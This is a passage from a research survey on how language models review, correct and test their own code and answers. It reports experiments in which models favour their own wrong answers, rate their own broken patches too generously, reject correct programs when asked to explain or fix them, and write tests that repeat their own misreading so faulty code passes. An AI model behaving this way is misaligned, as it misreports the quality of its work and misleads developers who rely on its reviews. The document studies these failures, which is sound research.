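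Strong models mostly favoured their own answers because those answers were correct. In mathematics pairs with exactly one correct answer, when the largest Qwen2.5 model chose its own answer, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time.

But when the same model's answer was wrong and the other answer was right, it chose its own 86% of the time on mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. Stronger models tended to make this mistake more often than weaker ones, although the trend was less clear for code.

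Both results can hold because a strong model is seldom wrong when a weaker one is right. Suppose a model compares its answers with a weaker model's on 100 questions where exactly one of the two is correct, and its own answer is correct on 90. It chooses its own answer on all 90, and also on 8 of the 10 questions it got wrong. Of the 98 verdicts in its own favour, 90 are correct, or 92%, but it has missed 80% of its errors. A reviewer can therefore look reliable overall and be nearly useless on the cases that need review.

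Chen and colleagues call these wrong choices harmful self-preference, but the model may instead have solved the problem again and repeated its mistake. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because no other model judged the same pairs. Models chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned in writing before the verdict, and models trained for long reasoning chose them least often. This also fits either explanation, since reasoning may reduce self-preference or help a model solve the problem correctly the second time.

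### The same patch in a different place

Khullar and colleagues isolated the effect of authorship by keeping the output the same and changing only where it appeared. They used problems from SWE-bench, whose official tests show whether a patch works, and chose ones that an older Llama model had failed to solve, to get plenty of broken patches. The AUROC of a model's ratings of its own patches was 0.99 in a fresh conversation, 0.92 in a follow-up turn and 0.89 in the turn in which it wrote the patch. Given one working and one broken patch, the ratings therefore put the two in the wrong order about 1% of the time in a fresh conversation and about 11% of the time in the turn in which the model wrote the patch.

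The paper is inconsistent about which model produced these results. Its text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, but according to the caption of the figure it refers to, GPT-5 rated its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's. If the caption is right, the 0.89 and 0.92 came from GPT-5, and the comparison with code from another author, where the AUROC was 0.99 in both self-review formats, also involves two different judges. The inconsistency matters less for the comparison between a fresh conversation and the author's own turn, because one model rated its own patches in both.

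Other evidence in the paper suggests that writing the code affects how a model rates it. Khullar and colleagues had models rate patches by each of the other models, again comparing a fresh conversation with the self-review formats. The increase in ratings was largest when the judge had written the patch.

On the harder problems that Kaddour and colleagues used, a separate copy of the model could barely tell working patches from broken ones, perhaps because the broken ones were more convincing. A fresh conversation therefore will not always give an AUROC of 0.99. It can remove the bias that comes from the patch's position, but it does not help a model detect errors it would miss in anyone's code.

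### Why fixed examples hide the bias

A developer can imitate self-review by inserting patches from elsewhere into the conversation as if the agent had written them. The format then matches real use, but the bias is often weak or absent.

Suppose broken patches score about 3 out of 10 in such a test and working ones about 8, so the developer accepts anything above 5. If the agent rates its own broken patches three points higher, they score about 6 and pass. To discover this, the developer would have to run the official tests on patches the agent had just written and compare the results with the agent's ratings.

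Telling a model that it wrote a patch does not produce the bias. Khullar and colleagues also asked models to rate the risk of patches that contained security flaws. They kept the patches in the user's message and varied only whether the prompt attributed them to the model itself, to another model, or to no one. Each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Ratings changed much more when the model reviewed a patch in the conversation where it had written it.

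The experiments do not establish why. One possible reason is that telling a model "you wrote this" only adds a claim to the prompt. The patch is still in a user's message, and models see many user messages that contain code to criticise. When the patch is in the model's own turn, it is the model's answer to the original request, and a low rating would contradict that answer. Khullar and colleagues suggest that training models to behave as coherent agents may distort their evaluations in this way.

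Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more hidden reasoning before it rated the insecure patches had no consistent effect on this bias. The contrast with Chen and colleagues' results suggests that self-attribution bias and harmful self-preference have at least partly different causes.

### Errors placed in the model's own turn

In Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, the change of place had a much larger effect. For example, the question is what 1 + 1 equals, and the answer given is 3. In one condition, the wrong answer is part of the user's message, and the model replies to it. In the other, the wrong answer stands at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. Tsui counted how often the model ended up with the right answer and defined the self-correction blind spot as:

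blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A blind spot of 0 means where the error appears makes no difference, and 1 means the model never corrects errors that appear in its own turn. On very simple questions, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered from 99.7% of the errors in the user's message but only 42.7% of those in its own turn, which gives a blind spot of 0.57.

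Across 14 open models that do not reason before answering, the average blind spot was 64.5%. It shrank by 89.3% when Tsui added the single word "Wait" after the error. The average accuracies on the three sets of problems were:

| Problems | Error in the model's turn | Same, followed by "Wait" | Error in the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very simple questions | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| School mathematics | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
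| Harder mathematics | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

The models could therefore have corrected many of these errors but did not. However, the two conditions differ in more than apparent authorship. A model has to respond when a user states that 1 + 1 is 3, but when the statement is in its own reply, nobody has asked for a check and it can simply end its turn, as it does in Tsui's example. The blind spot thus measures whether a model corrects itself unprompted, whereas Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating every time. This may be why errors the model had not made itself produced a large effect in one experiment and often little or none in the other.

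A similar objection applies to the success of "Wait". The word stops the reply from ending and suggests that something is wrong. Because Tsui used only wrong answers, that suggestion was always correct, and the results do not show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In five common sets of example responses, the typical response contained no words that signal a change of mind, such as "Wait" or "However". In two sets written by reasoning models, the typical response contained 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two sets reduced its blind spot by 76%. Accuracy on errors in the user's message fell somewhat on two of the three problem sets, which also shrinks the measured blind spot, but accuracy on errors in the model's turn rose far more. Reasoning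 models had a small blind spot or none, so the 64.5% figure does not apply to them.

An experiment on the activations of two small models is evidence that an error's position causally affects their accuracy. Tsui recorded the activations at the end of an error in each condition and averaged the difference between conditions. Shifting Llama 3.1 8B's activations towards the state for a user's message raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size left it at 1.9%. The model reached 65.2% when the errors really were in the user's message. "Wait" hardly changed the activations in this direction, so it seems to work in some other way. The experiment always changed the speaker and the turn together, so it cannot show which of them matters.

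### Planted errors and real ones

Tsui planted most of the errors in the benchmark, because a model that fails to correct its own real mistake might not know the answer. But a planted error may be easier to catch than one the model would make itself, and Tsui accepts that the 64.5% is not an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in practice.

To check the result on real errors, Tsui collected wrong answers that three small models had given to mathematical and factual questions and had not corrected at the time. Tsui then showed each model its own errors in a user's message, and the models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Some of these corrections may not be due to moving the error into a user's message, since the models might also have succeeded by simply trying the question again.

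So the models still failed to correct roughly nine in ten of these errors when the errors appeared in the user's message. Many of the problems were probably too hard for such small models, but when Tsui left out the two hardest sources of mathematics problems, the share corrected rose only to between 10.5% and 12.5%. For these models, most of the difficulty came from the error itself rather than from who appeared to have made it. That fits the evidence of own-error dependence in fresh conversations. Authorship may matter more for a strong model whose broken patches are easy to spot when they aren't presented as its own work, as seems to have been the case in Khullar and colleagues' experiment.

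### A mathematical explanation that does not work

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a formal theory of the blind spot. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's hidden state and ask whether the following steps enlarge it or shrink it. Each step multiplies the disturbance by a matrix J, so after T steps:

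final disturbance = J_T × … × J_2 × J_1 × initial disturbance

The spectral radius of the combined matrix, written ρ, is the size of its largest eigenvalue. If the matrix acts again and again, every disturbance eventually dies out when ρ is below 1, and some disturbances grow when it is above 1. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1, because its own errors then never fade. They also claim that a word such as "Wait" triggers correction when the relative size of its effect on the hidden state, κ, passes a threshold:

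κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

The theory does not fit the experiment it is meant to explain. It attributes the blind spot to the model's own error being a disturbance in the hidden state, while a user's error is ordinary text in the prompt. Tsui's benchmark was built to exclude that difference by presenting both errors as ordinary text with the same wording.

The threshold for "Wait" has a separate problem. It is 0 when ρ is 1 and negative when ρ is larger. Petrova and Vejsiu report a ρ of 1.31 for a Llama model, which gives a threshold of −0.13, so any word with any effect at all should remove the blind spot. They concede that the threshold is meaningless in this range, but their theory predicts a blind spot only in this range. To reproduce the effect of "Wait", they set ρ to 0.95, a value at which the theory predicts no blind spot. The threshold is then 0.026, and their estimate of κ for "Wait"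 (0.243) is well above it.

The proof of the threshold also has a reversed inequality. Its steps show that ρ stays below 1 after the word is added only if κ is smaller than the threshold, but its conclusion is that κ must be larger.

The reported measurements give the theory little support. Two text models trained on example responses had a ρ above 1 and blind spots of over 60%, while two trained by reinforcement learning (in which a model earns rewards for good answers) had a ρ below 1 and blind spots of under 10%. But those models differ in many other ways, including how often their training data included corrections. Petrova and Vejsiu also report an unaided blind spot of 64.5% across their four text models, the same figure as Tsui's average for 14 models, but the four individual rates they list average about 36%. Tsui's explanation from training data is narrower, but an experiment that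 changed the training data supports it.

### Bias without recognition

Self-attribution bias is strongest when a model reviews its own output, and Khullar and colleagues infer that models must recognise that output in some way. Yet models can barely identify their own code when asked. GPT-5 may show both patterns. If the figure caption is right, it overrated its own broken patches, but in *Style, Not Self* it never claimed a solution as its own.

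Where the code appeared explains only part of this. *Style, Not Self* showed code in a user's message, which is also where Khullar and colleagues found accurate ratings. But St. Amand and colleagues also tested recognition in the model's own turn. When the model saw a single text there and the other authors were equally strong, every model's estimated accuracy was within 5 percentage points of guessing. Placing a text in the model's turn evidently does not enable the model to say whether it wrote the text.

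A more promising explanation is that the rating depends on information the model does not use when asked about authorship, perhaps the text's familiarity. A model tends to write text to which it assigns high probability, and Khullar and colleagues cite work by Wataoka and colleagues that traced self-preference to a preference for such text. Familiarity could raise a rating even if the model could not identify the reason. But familiarity alone cannot explain self-attribution bias, because the same patch should be about as familiar in a fresh conversation, where the ratings were accurate.

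The bias apparently depends on both the model's own text and the conversation that produced it. Lindsey's experiment with planted words suggests why. Claude usually disowned an unrelated word planted in its reply, but often accepted the word as its own when its earlier activations had been altered to match. If something similar happens with code, the model's own patch would fit what it had been about to write, and it might treat that fit as a sign that the patch is correct. A patch from elsewhere would not fit, so the model would judge it as someone else's work. In a new conversation, the earlier activations would be gone, so the model would lose both the bias and this way of recognizing its own work. Nobody has tested this explanation on code. A direct test would use the same model and patches to compare how much its ratings rise when a patch appears in its own turn with how well it can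 identify the patches it wrote.

A developer therefore can't reliably tell whether a model's review will be biased by asking the model if it wrote the code. Hiding the author's name is unlikely to reduce the bias much. Moving the code to a new conversation removes the cue that matters most, but it's unclear how much this improves real reviews.

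## Reviewing and rewriting one's own code

Users often ask a model to correct its code as well as judge it, so a wrong judgment can break a working program. A good review of the largest-number function would replace the starting value of 0 with the first number in the list. A bad review might leave the 0 in place, or it might introduce an error into a version that was already correct, which is called a regression.

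### Early hopes and doubts

Two methods from 2023 made self-correction popular. In Self-Refine, one model writes a draft, comments on it and uses those comments to revise it, over several rounds. Self-Debug teaches a model to repair its code using a record of what happened when the code ran, which gives the model new information that it doesn't get in Self-Refine.

Those comments were often not enough. Huang and colleagues reported that models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying could make their answers worse. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues that found no successful self-correction based on a prompted model's own feedback, except in tasks exceptionally well suited to it. Part of the difficulty is finding the mistake. Tyen and colleagues, cited in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*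 (Zhang, 2026), showed that a model may be unable to find an error that it can correct once someone points it out.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by Olausson and colleagues on Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models' feedback on their own code was also poor, so repairing their own programs brought only modest gains. The gains were largest when a stronger model repaired a weaker one's programs, and human debugging worked much better than the model's own feedback.

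Developers have since begun using reinforcement learning to train models to check and correct their answers, and Tsui found little or no self-correction blind spot in reasoning models. Coding agents also routinely run their programs, which gives them outside feedback. The claim that models cannot correct themselves without such feedback is no longer generally true, but whether a review helps depends on how many errors it introduces as well as how many it fixes.

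### The balance of fixes and regressions

The fix rate is the share of wrong drafts that a review corrects, and the break rate is the share of right drafts that it makes wrong. Together with the quality of the drafts, they determine what the review achieves:

net change in accuracy = (share wrong × fix rate) − (share right × break rate)

Two of Zhang's results show how much the effect of revision depends on initial accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B revised its answers to school mathematics problems, and Llama 3.1 70B revised its answers to yes-or-no questions about short texts. Both corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller model changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with only 5.4% for the larger model. Yet the smaller model's accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points, while the larger model's fell by 1.1. This happened because the smaller model started with only 17.4% of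 its answers right, while the larger one started with 89.3% right.

A review makes no difference overall when it fixes as many drafts as it breaks. This happens when the share of right drafts equals the fix rate divided by the sum of the fix rate and the rate at which the review breaks right drafts. For the larger model, that share is about 87%, slightly below the share it started with, so its reviews did slightly more harm than good. As models get better at writing code, their reviews have to become more cautious to avoid doing harm.

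Zhang tested 29 open models on three kinds of question, none of them about code. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task. As a possible remedy, Zhang trained small classifiers to choose which answers to revise, based on features of the first answer such as the model's confidence. Qwen2.5 7B scored 80.8% on the reading questions without revision, 72.3% when it revised every answer and 86.0% when a classifier chose. But for Qwen3-Coder 30B on questions about cause and effect, accuracy stayed at 56.1% with the classifier, while revising every answer raised it to 83.7%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records are not enough to confirm that every classifier was tested on separate data.

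The classifier's task is harder than spotting likely errors, because a model may correctly flag a kind of question it often gets wrong and still answer incorrectly when it tries again.

### Two models and 116 programming tasks

Xiang and colleagues measured fixes and regressions in code. Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each wrote Python solutions to 116 recent competition problems of medium or high difficulty. Each model then reviewed both sets of drafts. The prompt included the problem and the draft but did not name the draft's author. The reviewer could not run code and had to return a complete program, either the original or a corrected version. A program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests.

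| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong drafts fixed | Right drafts broken | Pass rate before | Pass rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6% | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4% | 82.8% |

For GPT-5.5's review of its own drafts, the formula gives (28.4% × 63.6%) − (71.6% × 7.2%), a substantial gain of 12.9 points without any outside feedback. Claude gained nothing from reviewing its own drafts, because its three fixes and three regressions cancelled out. All the changes in the table except Claude's self-review were statistically significant.

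Claude's self-review had only ten wrong drafts to correct, presumably the ones with the least obvious errors. Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude had already done much of its checking before it answered, since it averaged 86 seconds per task, compared with 39 for GPT-5.5. For anyone free to choose which model writes the code, Claude alone was also a better choice than GPT-5.5 with self-review. It passed 91.4% of tasks at 23 cents each, compared with 84.5% at 31 cents.

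The pass rate of Claude's drafts fell by 8.6 points when GPT-5.5 rewrote them, and the quality of the drafts explains only a small part of that drop. If GPT-5.5 had fixed and broken them at the same rates as its own drafts, the pass rate would have fallen by about one point. It fell further because GPT-5.5 broke 12% of Claude's correct drafts, compared with 7% of its own.

Xiang and colleagues read some of the programs and propose a reason. They think GPT-5.5 tends to discard a draft's structure and start again when unsure, as when it replaced a working method for finding running medians with one that failed. They suggest that Claude tends to keep the structure and repair one detail. However, they did not count how often either model rewrote a draft, and their table lists their example of a careful repair by Claude as GPT-5.5 repairing its own code. In another case, Claude fixed GPT-5.5's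 solution without changing the program's logic, only removing formatting marks that had stopped the evaluator from reading it.

### Finding the error or solving the problem again

The final pass rates depended much more on the reviewer than on the writer. They were 89.7% and 91.4% with Claude as reviewer, and 84.5% and 82.8% with GPT-5.5. Claude's figures are close to what it achieved when writing solutions itself, so it may have largely solved each problem again rather than revising the draft.

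Simply replacing the draft with a new solution can't fully explain GPT-5.5's improvement on its own drafts, because the new solution should have passed about 71.6% of the time, as the first one did. But GPT-5.5 could have solved the problem again, compared the two versions and kept the one that looked better, without finding an error by reading the draft. The experiment never had a model make a second attempt without seeing the first, so the results don't separate skill at finding errors from the benefit of another attempt.

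*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) included that comparison for much smaller models. Three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder attempted 378 short Python tasks, with up to eight retries when a program failed its tests. In one condition, the model received only the original task again. In the other three, it also saw its failed program, along with only a notice that the program was wrong, the test output, or the test output and an instruction to diagnose the failure in writing before trying again. The table gives the share of tasks solved by the end.

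| Model size | First attempt only | Task alone | Failed program and notice | Failed program and test output | Test output and written diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

Repairing code using test output raised the smallest model's score by 12.2 points over a single attempt, but the score was 6.1 points lower than when the model started again instead. Without the second comparison, the gain would have seemed to come from the feedback rather than from having more attempts.

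Verma attributes the loss to anchoring. Models that saw their failed program returned a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% for models that started again. Adding solved examples from other tasks to the prompt had no measurable effect, so prompt length alone does not explain the loss. The loss was larger for models whose first attempts were worse, and the same pattern appeared in two DeepSeek models. At 7 billion parameters, the differences between repairing and starting again were no longer significant.

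Repair may work better than independent attempts for more capable models. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) found that repair from error messages did at least as well as independent attempts for three of four models, all but one with 8 billion parameters. A 70-billion-parameter model solved 2.4 percentage points more of the tasks by repair and used less than half the tokens. In both experiments, though, the model received test results that showed when its code had failed. A model that reviews its own code without tests may never make a second attempt, because it may not detect that the first one failed.

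Making extra attempts also compares well with self-review when the aim is better code and not just correct code. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, gave ten techniques equal numbers of model calls and measured maintainability, efficiency and security. The simplest alternative to self-review was to write several programs and keep the one that an automatic code analyser ranked best. In most comparisons, this matched or beat self-refinement and a separate reviewer agent on complexity, security and other measures that the ranking did not use. On an older coding benchmark, almost every technique made the two strongest models' programs less correct than a single attempt. No technique clearly changed correctness on contests held after the models' training, so the loss may be specific to that benchmark.

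### When a review looks too hard for errors

The wording of the request may cause some of the damage. Xiang and colleagues prompted the reviewer to identify bugs, missing cases and inefficiencies, and always asked for a final program. A model that infers from this that something must be wrong will change code that works.

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* tested this tendency, called over-correction, on more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. Five models judged whether each program met its requirements. One prompt required only a yes or no, another also required an explanation, and the longest required both, plus a corrected program if the answer was no.

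On a set of 164 tasks, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26.2% of correct programs when it gave only a verdict, 58.5% when it also had to explain the verdict, and 73.2% when it had to offer a fix as well. Under the longest prompt it accepted none of the 164 buggy programs, but it had accepted only 4 under the simplest.

With the longer prompts, GPT-4o had to give its verdict before explaining or repairing the code. It does not reason before it answers, so writing the explanation could hardly have caused it to reject the code. Apparently, the instruction to explain and repair the code was enough to cause the rejection.

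The effect varied between models. The share of correct programs rejected rose from 26.2% to 36.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 25.6% to 34.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Asking Mistral Small for an explanation alone lowered its false rejections from 35.9% to 31.1% but raised its false acceptances. These are older models, and they were judging benchmark programs rather than their own work.

When the models explained a false rejection, they claimed a flaw in the program's logic in 48% of their explanations, often without giving an input that would show it. In another 14%, they relied on a requirement the task never stated. For the largest-number function, a reviewer might insist that the code handle text as well as numbers. If the reviewer had to name a list on which the function returns the wrong number, it would have trouble defending this objection but could easily defend one about the starting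 value.

*Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, tested prompts that don't ask for a fix. One asked models to summarise what the program should do, summarise what the code does, and then compare the two. With this prompt, GPT-4o recognised 85.4% of correct programs on the same 164 tasks, up from 52.4% when it was asked only for a verdict. But the measure covered only correct programs, so a prompt that made the model approve everything would have scored 100%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no better on these tasks with the comparison prompt than when asked only for a verdict.

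Zhang found that wording affects revision in a similar way. Eleven models revised the same first answers to the reading questions under five instructions. Average accuracy fell under all five, but least under the neutral one. Instructions that pushed harder for a change added more regressions than fixes. So a developer can't make a reviewer more accurate just by telling it to be tougher.

### Fresh conversations and second models

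A reviewer in a fresh conversation avoids self-attribution bias, and Song tested whether it also finds more errors. Song used 30 Korean pieces with planted errors, and later compared Claude with GPT-5.4 on the same pieces. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the pieces and reviewed each one under several conditions, including in the original conversation, a second time in that conversation, and in a new conversation that contained only the finished piece.

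Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors a review finds with the share of its reported problems that match a planted error. The first version of the paper reported a clear advantage for the fresh conversation, based on the first of three runs. In a later re-analysis of all usable runs, the fresh conversation scored 28.6% and the single review in the original conversation scored 27.1%, a difference that is not significant (p = 0.26). The fresh conversation scored highest only in the first run. In the second, it scored 25.0% and the review in the original conversation scored 28.6%.

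Song made the correction after finding problems in the records. In one run of the original-conversation reviews, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so Song could not confirm that a model had produced them and excluded the run. The fresh conversation's advantage would still have been significant with that run included. The records of the other runs contain no raw model output either. Differences in language also complicate the comparison. Reviews in the original conversation were in Korean and many of the fresh ones were in English, but the scoring program compared them all with Korean descriptions of the errors.

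The advantage of reviewing in a new conversation over a second review in the original one did remain. That second review scored 21.7% and raised more false alarms than a single review. If a developer wants to pay for another review, a new conversation seems better, though the same doubts about language and records apply.

This is much weaker support for fresh conversations than Khullar and colleagues found, but their experiment measured how generously a model rates a patch, not which errors it finds. Song's later experiment suggests that a fresh conversation hardly changes which errors Claude finds. The errors Claude found in fresh conversations overlapped by 60% with those it found in the original conversation, compared with 52% between two fresh conversations. The overlap between Claude and GPT-5.4 was 46%. Changing the model seems to affect which errors a review finds more than changing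 the conversation does, although these figures also depend on how many errors each reviewer finds.

Whether a second model is worth using depends on the model and the material. On code, Claude in a fresh conversation had the highest F1, at 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4. On tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored 42.1% and Claude 24.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better overall than Claude reviewing in its original conversation. About 9% of the other models' false alarms came from gaps in their own knowledge, and most of these were claims that a real tool or feature did not exist.

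The advantage of one review by each model over two by Claude also needs some caution, because Song's main figures for it come from the first run, which was the best one for both. Across different combinations of runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the planted errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%. GPT-5.4 also ran in a tool that could read files, and nobody recorded which folder it had access to. Its reviews never mention the answer files, which is some evidence, but not proof, that it couldn't see them.

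### Building on one's own mistakes

A coding agent usually builds on code it has already written, so an error it misses can cause later ones. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured this in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* with 280 chains of 20 requests each, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. Ten agents worked through the chains, with a new conversation for each request. Hidden tests checked the code after every request, but the agents never saw the results. On average, they completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of chains.

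To find out whether agents write code that is hard to build on, Cuadron and Gupta gave them the same request with either the human developers' code or the agent's own code as the starting point. The agent's code had already passed the hidden tests. The success rate was about one percentage point lower on the agent's own code, with individual models ranging from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher. Working with code that followed their own habits therefore gave agents no noticeable advantage and at most a small disadvantage.

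Undetected mistakes do far more harm. After a single undetected mistake, agents failed the next request 18 percentage points more often on average, counting only failures of that request's own tests. Some of this increase arose because difficult requests tend to follow one another. But most of it seems to come from the mistake itself, because agents failed the same requests 9 to 19 points less often, depending on the model, when they worked on the developers' code instead of their own.

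Cuadron and Gupta then asked whether a review could catch these mistakes. Each of the ten models reviewed 109 wrong implementations by every model, itself included. For each wrong implementation, it also reviewed a correct one of the same request by the same model. The reviewers did not know which model had written the code, and they could write and run tests.

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Pairs judged correctly |
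|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 8% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89% | 3% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 4% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 | 55% | 42% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 58% | 9% |

The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted most of the wrong code. The three GPT models were stricter, but with correct and wrong code alike. GPT-6 Astra rejected 60% of wrong implementations and 58% of correct ones, so its rejections were almost no help in telling them apart. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the ten models, but it both accepted the correct version and rejected the wrong one in only 19% of pairs.

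These results look much worse than those from GPT-5.5's useful review of its own competition programs, but the errors were different. GPT-5.5 had not run its competition drafts. The wrong implementations in the chains came from agents that had already tested their work and submitted it as finished, so the easier mistakes were probably gone.

The three GPT models, which were the strict reviewers, were much less strict with their own code. They accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other models'. They also rejected only 14% to 34% of their own correct code, compared with 45% to 61% of other models'. Because the leniency was nearly as large for correct code as for wrong code, most of it can't be due to a particular difficulty in noticing their own errors. A strict reviewer may reject code that departs from its own reading of a request, and its own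 code will usually fit that reading whether or not the reading is right. Claude Opus 5.5 showed a smaller gap, accepting 91% of its own wrong implementations and 75% of other models'.

The agents were better at repairing mistakes than at noticing them. On their own, they repaired 8% to 30% of newly failing tests during the next request. When told only that verification had failed, they repaired 28% to 60%. Restarting on the same code without this message did not help, so the improvement came from the information rather than the extra attempt. Sending one such message after every failed request raised average chain completion from 51% to 59%, but the repairs also made agents more likely to break something that had worked.

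Cuadron and Gupta also sent the message to GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra after some correct submissions. About 2% of these needless repairs broke the code, a lower rate than in any of the reviews by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, even though the message told the agents outright that their correct code was wrong. Unlike those reviewers, the agents could run the code before changing it.

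## Tests written by the model that wrote the code

A model that can run its code doesn't have to predict what the code will do by reading it. If the model runs the largest-number function on −4 and −2, the function returns 0 instead of −2, however convincing the code looks. Writing tests without running them is a weaker safeguard. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) prompted older models to write test cases before judging a program, but superficial features such as comments and variable names still swayed the models' verdicts.

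A test needs an input and an expected result, and running the code provides neither. For the largest-number function, the hard part is choosing the input. A model that thinks of trying negative numbers will almost certainly know that −2 is larger than −4, so its test will expose the bug. But if a model has misunderstood the task, its expected result may be wrong too.

### A test that repeats the mistake

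Suppose a shop offers free shipping on orders over $50. A model misreads this as $50 or more, and writes a function that makes shipping free when the total is at least 50. It then tests the function on either side of the limit and at the limit itself:

| Order | Correct answer | Function's answer | Expected result in the model's test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $49 | Not free | Not free | Not free | Pass |
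| $50 | Not free | Free | Free | Pass |
| $51 | Free | Free | Free | Pass |

The model chose an input that could expose the error, but the test passes because the model based both the function and the expected result on the same misreading. If a programmer later corrects the function, the $50 test will fail and make the correction look like a mistake.

The wrong expected result could have two causes. The model may still be misreading the rule, in which case it would write the same test without seeing the function. Or it may have read the rule correctly, written the wrong comparison by accident, and then taken the expected result from the code. Hiding the code from the model would help only in the second case.

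### Testing before and after coding

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much seeing faulty code harms the tests a model writes. They used five models and Python tasks from HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench. Each task comes with a description, a correct reference program and tests.

To collect faulty programs, they had each model write ten solutions per task at a temperature of 0.8. They kept programs that ran but gave wrong answers, and discarded any that failed more than half of the reference tests. If several remained for a task, they chose the one that failed the fewest tests, so the faults were harder to find than usual. (The paper doesn't make clear whether the model that wrote the tests had always written the faulty program too.)

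The models could revise their tests only to fix errors that stopped the tests from running. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference program.

In the main comparison, a model wrote tests either in a new conversation with only the task description, or in a conversation where the faulty program appeared as its own earlier reply. Tests written from the description alone detected 25% of the faults, while tests written after the code detected about 14%.

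Konstantinou and colleagues also tried giving the model the description and code together in a new conversation, and tried three prompting methods meant to improve tests. The table shows how many percentage points lower each approach's fault detection rate was than that of tests written from the description alone.

| Model | Description and code | Summarise the code first | Reason before writing tests | Check and revise the tests | Same conversation as the code |
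|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 15.2 | 17.5 | 14.1 | 16.0 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 18.2 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 12.9 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 7.9 |

No prompting method offset the harm of seeing the code, and neither did the built-in reasoning that Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini also used. Continuing the coding conversation did about as much harm as pasting the code into a new one, so the harm seems to come mostly from seeing the code, whoever appears to have written it. This comparison could understate the effect of authorship, though, because the researchers had inserted the faulty program into the conversation instead of having the model write it.

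The models made little use of the description when they could also see the code. Tests written from the code alone detected only 1.9 points fewer faults on average than tests written from both.

Writing more tests didn't solve the problem. Claude Haiku produced 7,789 tests when it checked and revised them, and 4,374 when it worked from the description alone, but the larger set detected fewer faults. A test triggers a fault when it uses an input on which the faulty and correct programs give different answers. Tests written from the description alone often triggered fewer faults but still detected more, so their expected results must have been right more often.

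The researchers made the MBPP descriptions vaguer in three different ways. Tests written from these descriptions alone still detected 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults than tests written from a description accompanied by faulty code.

But even when the model could not see the code, its tests missed 75% of the faults; seeing the code added about 11 misses per 100 faulty programs. Probably no test triggered some of the faults missed with the code hidden, since the researchers had selected programs that failed on few inputs. In other cases, the model may have misunderstood the task in the same way again, as own-error dependence would predict. Having a different model write tests from the same descriptions would help to separate these causes.

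### Bugs that people wrote

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, studied bugs made by human programmers, so a model's tests could not be repeating a mistake the model had made while coding. They used buggy and corrected versions of 318 Java methods (functions) from 17 open-source projects. Eleven models wrote tests after seeing one version or the other, and the researchers ran every test on both.

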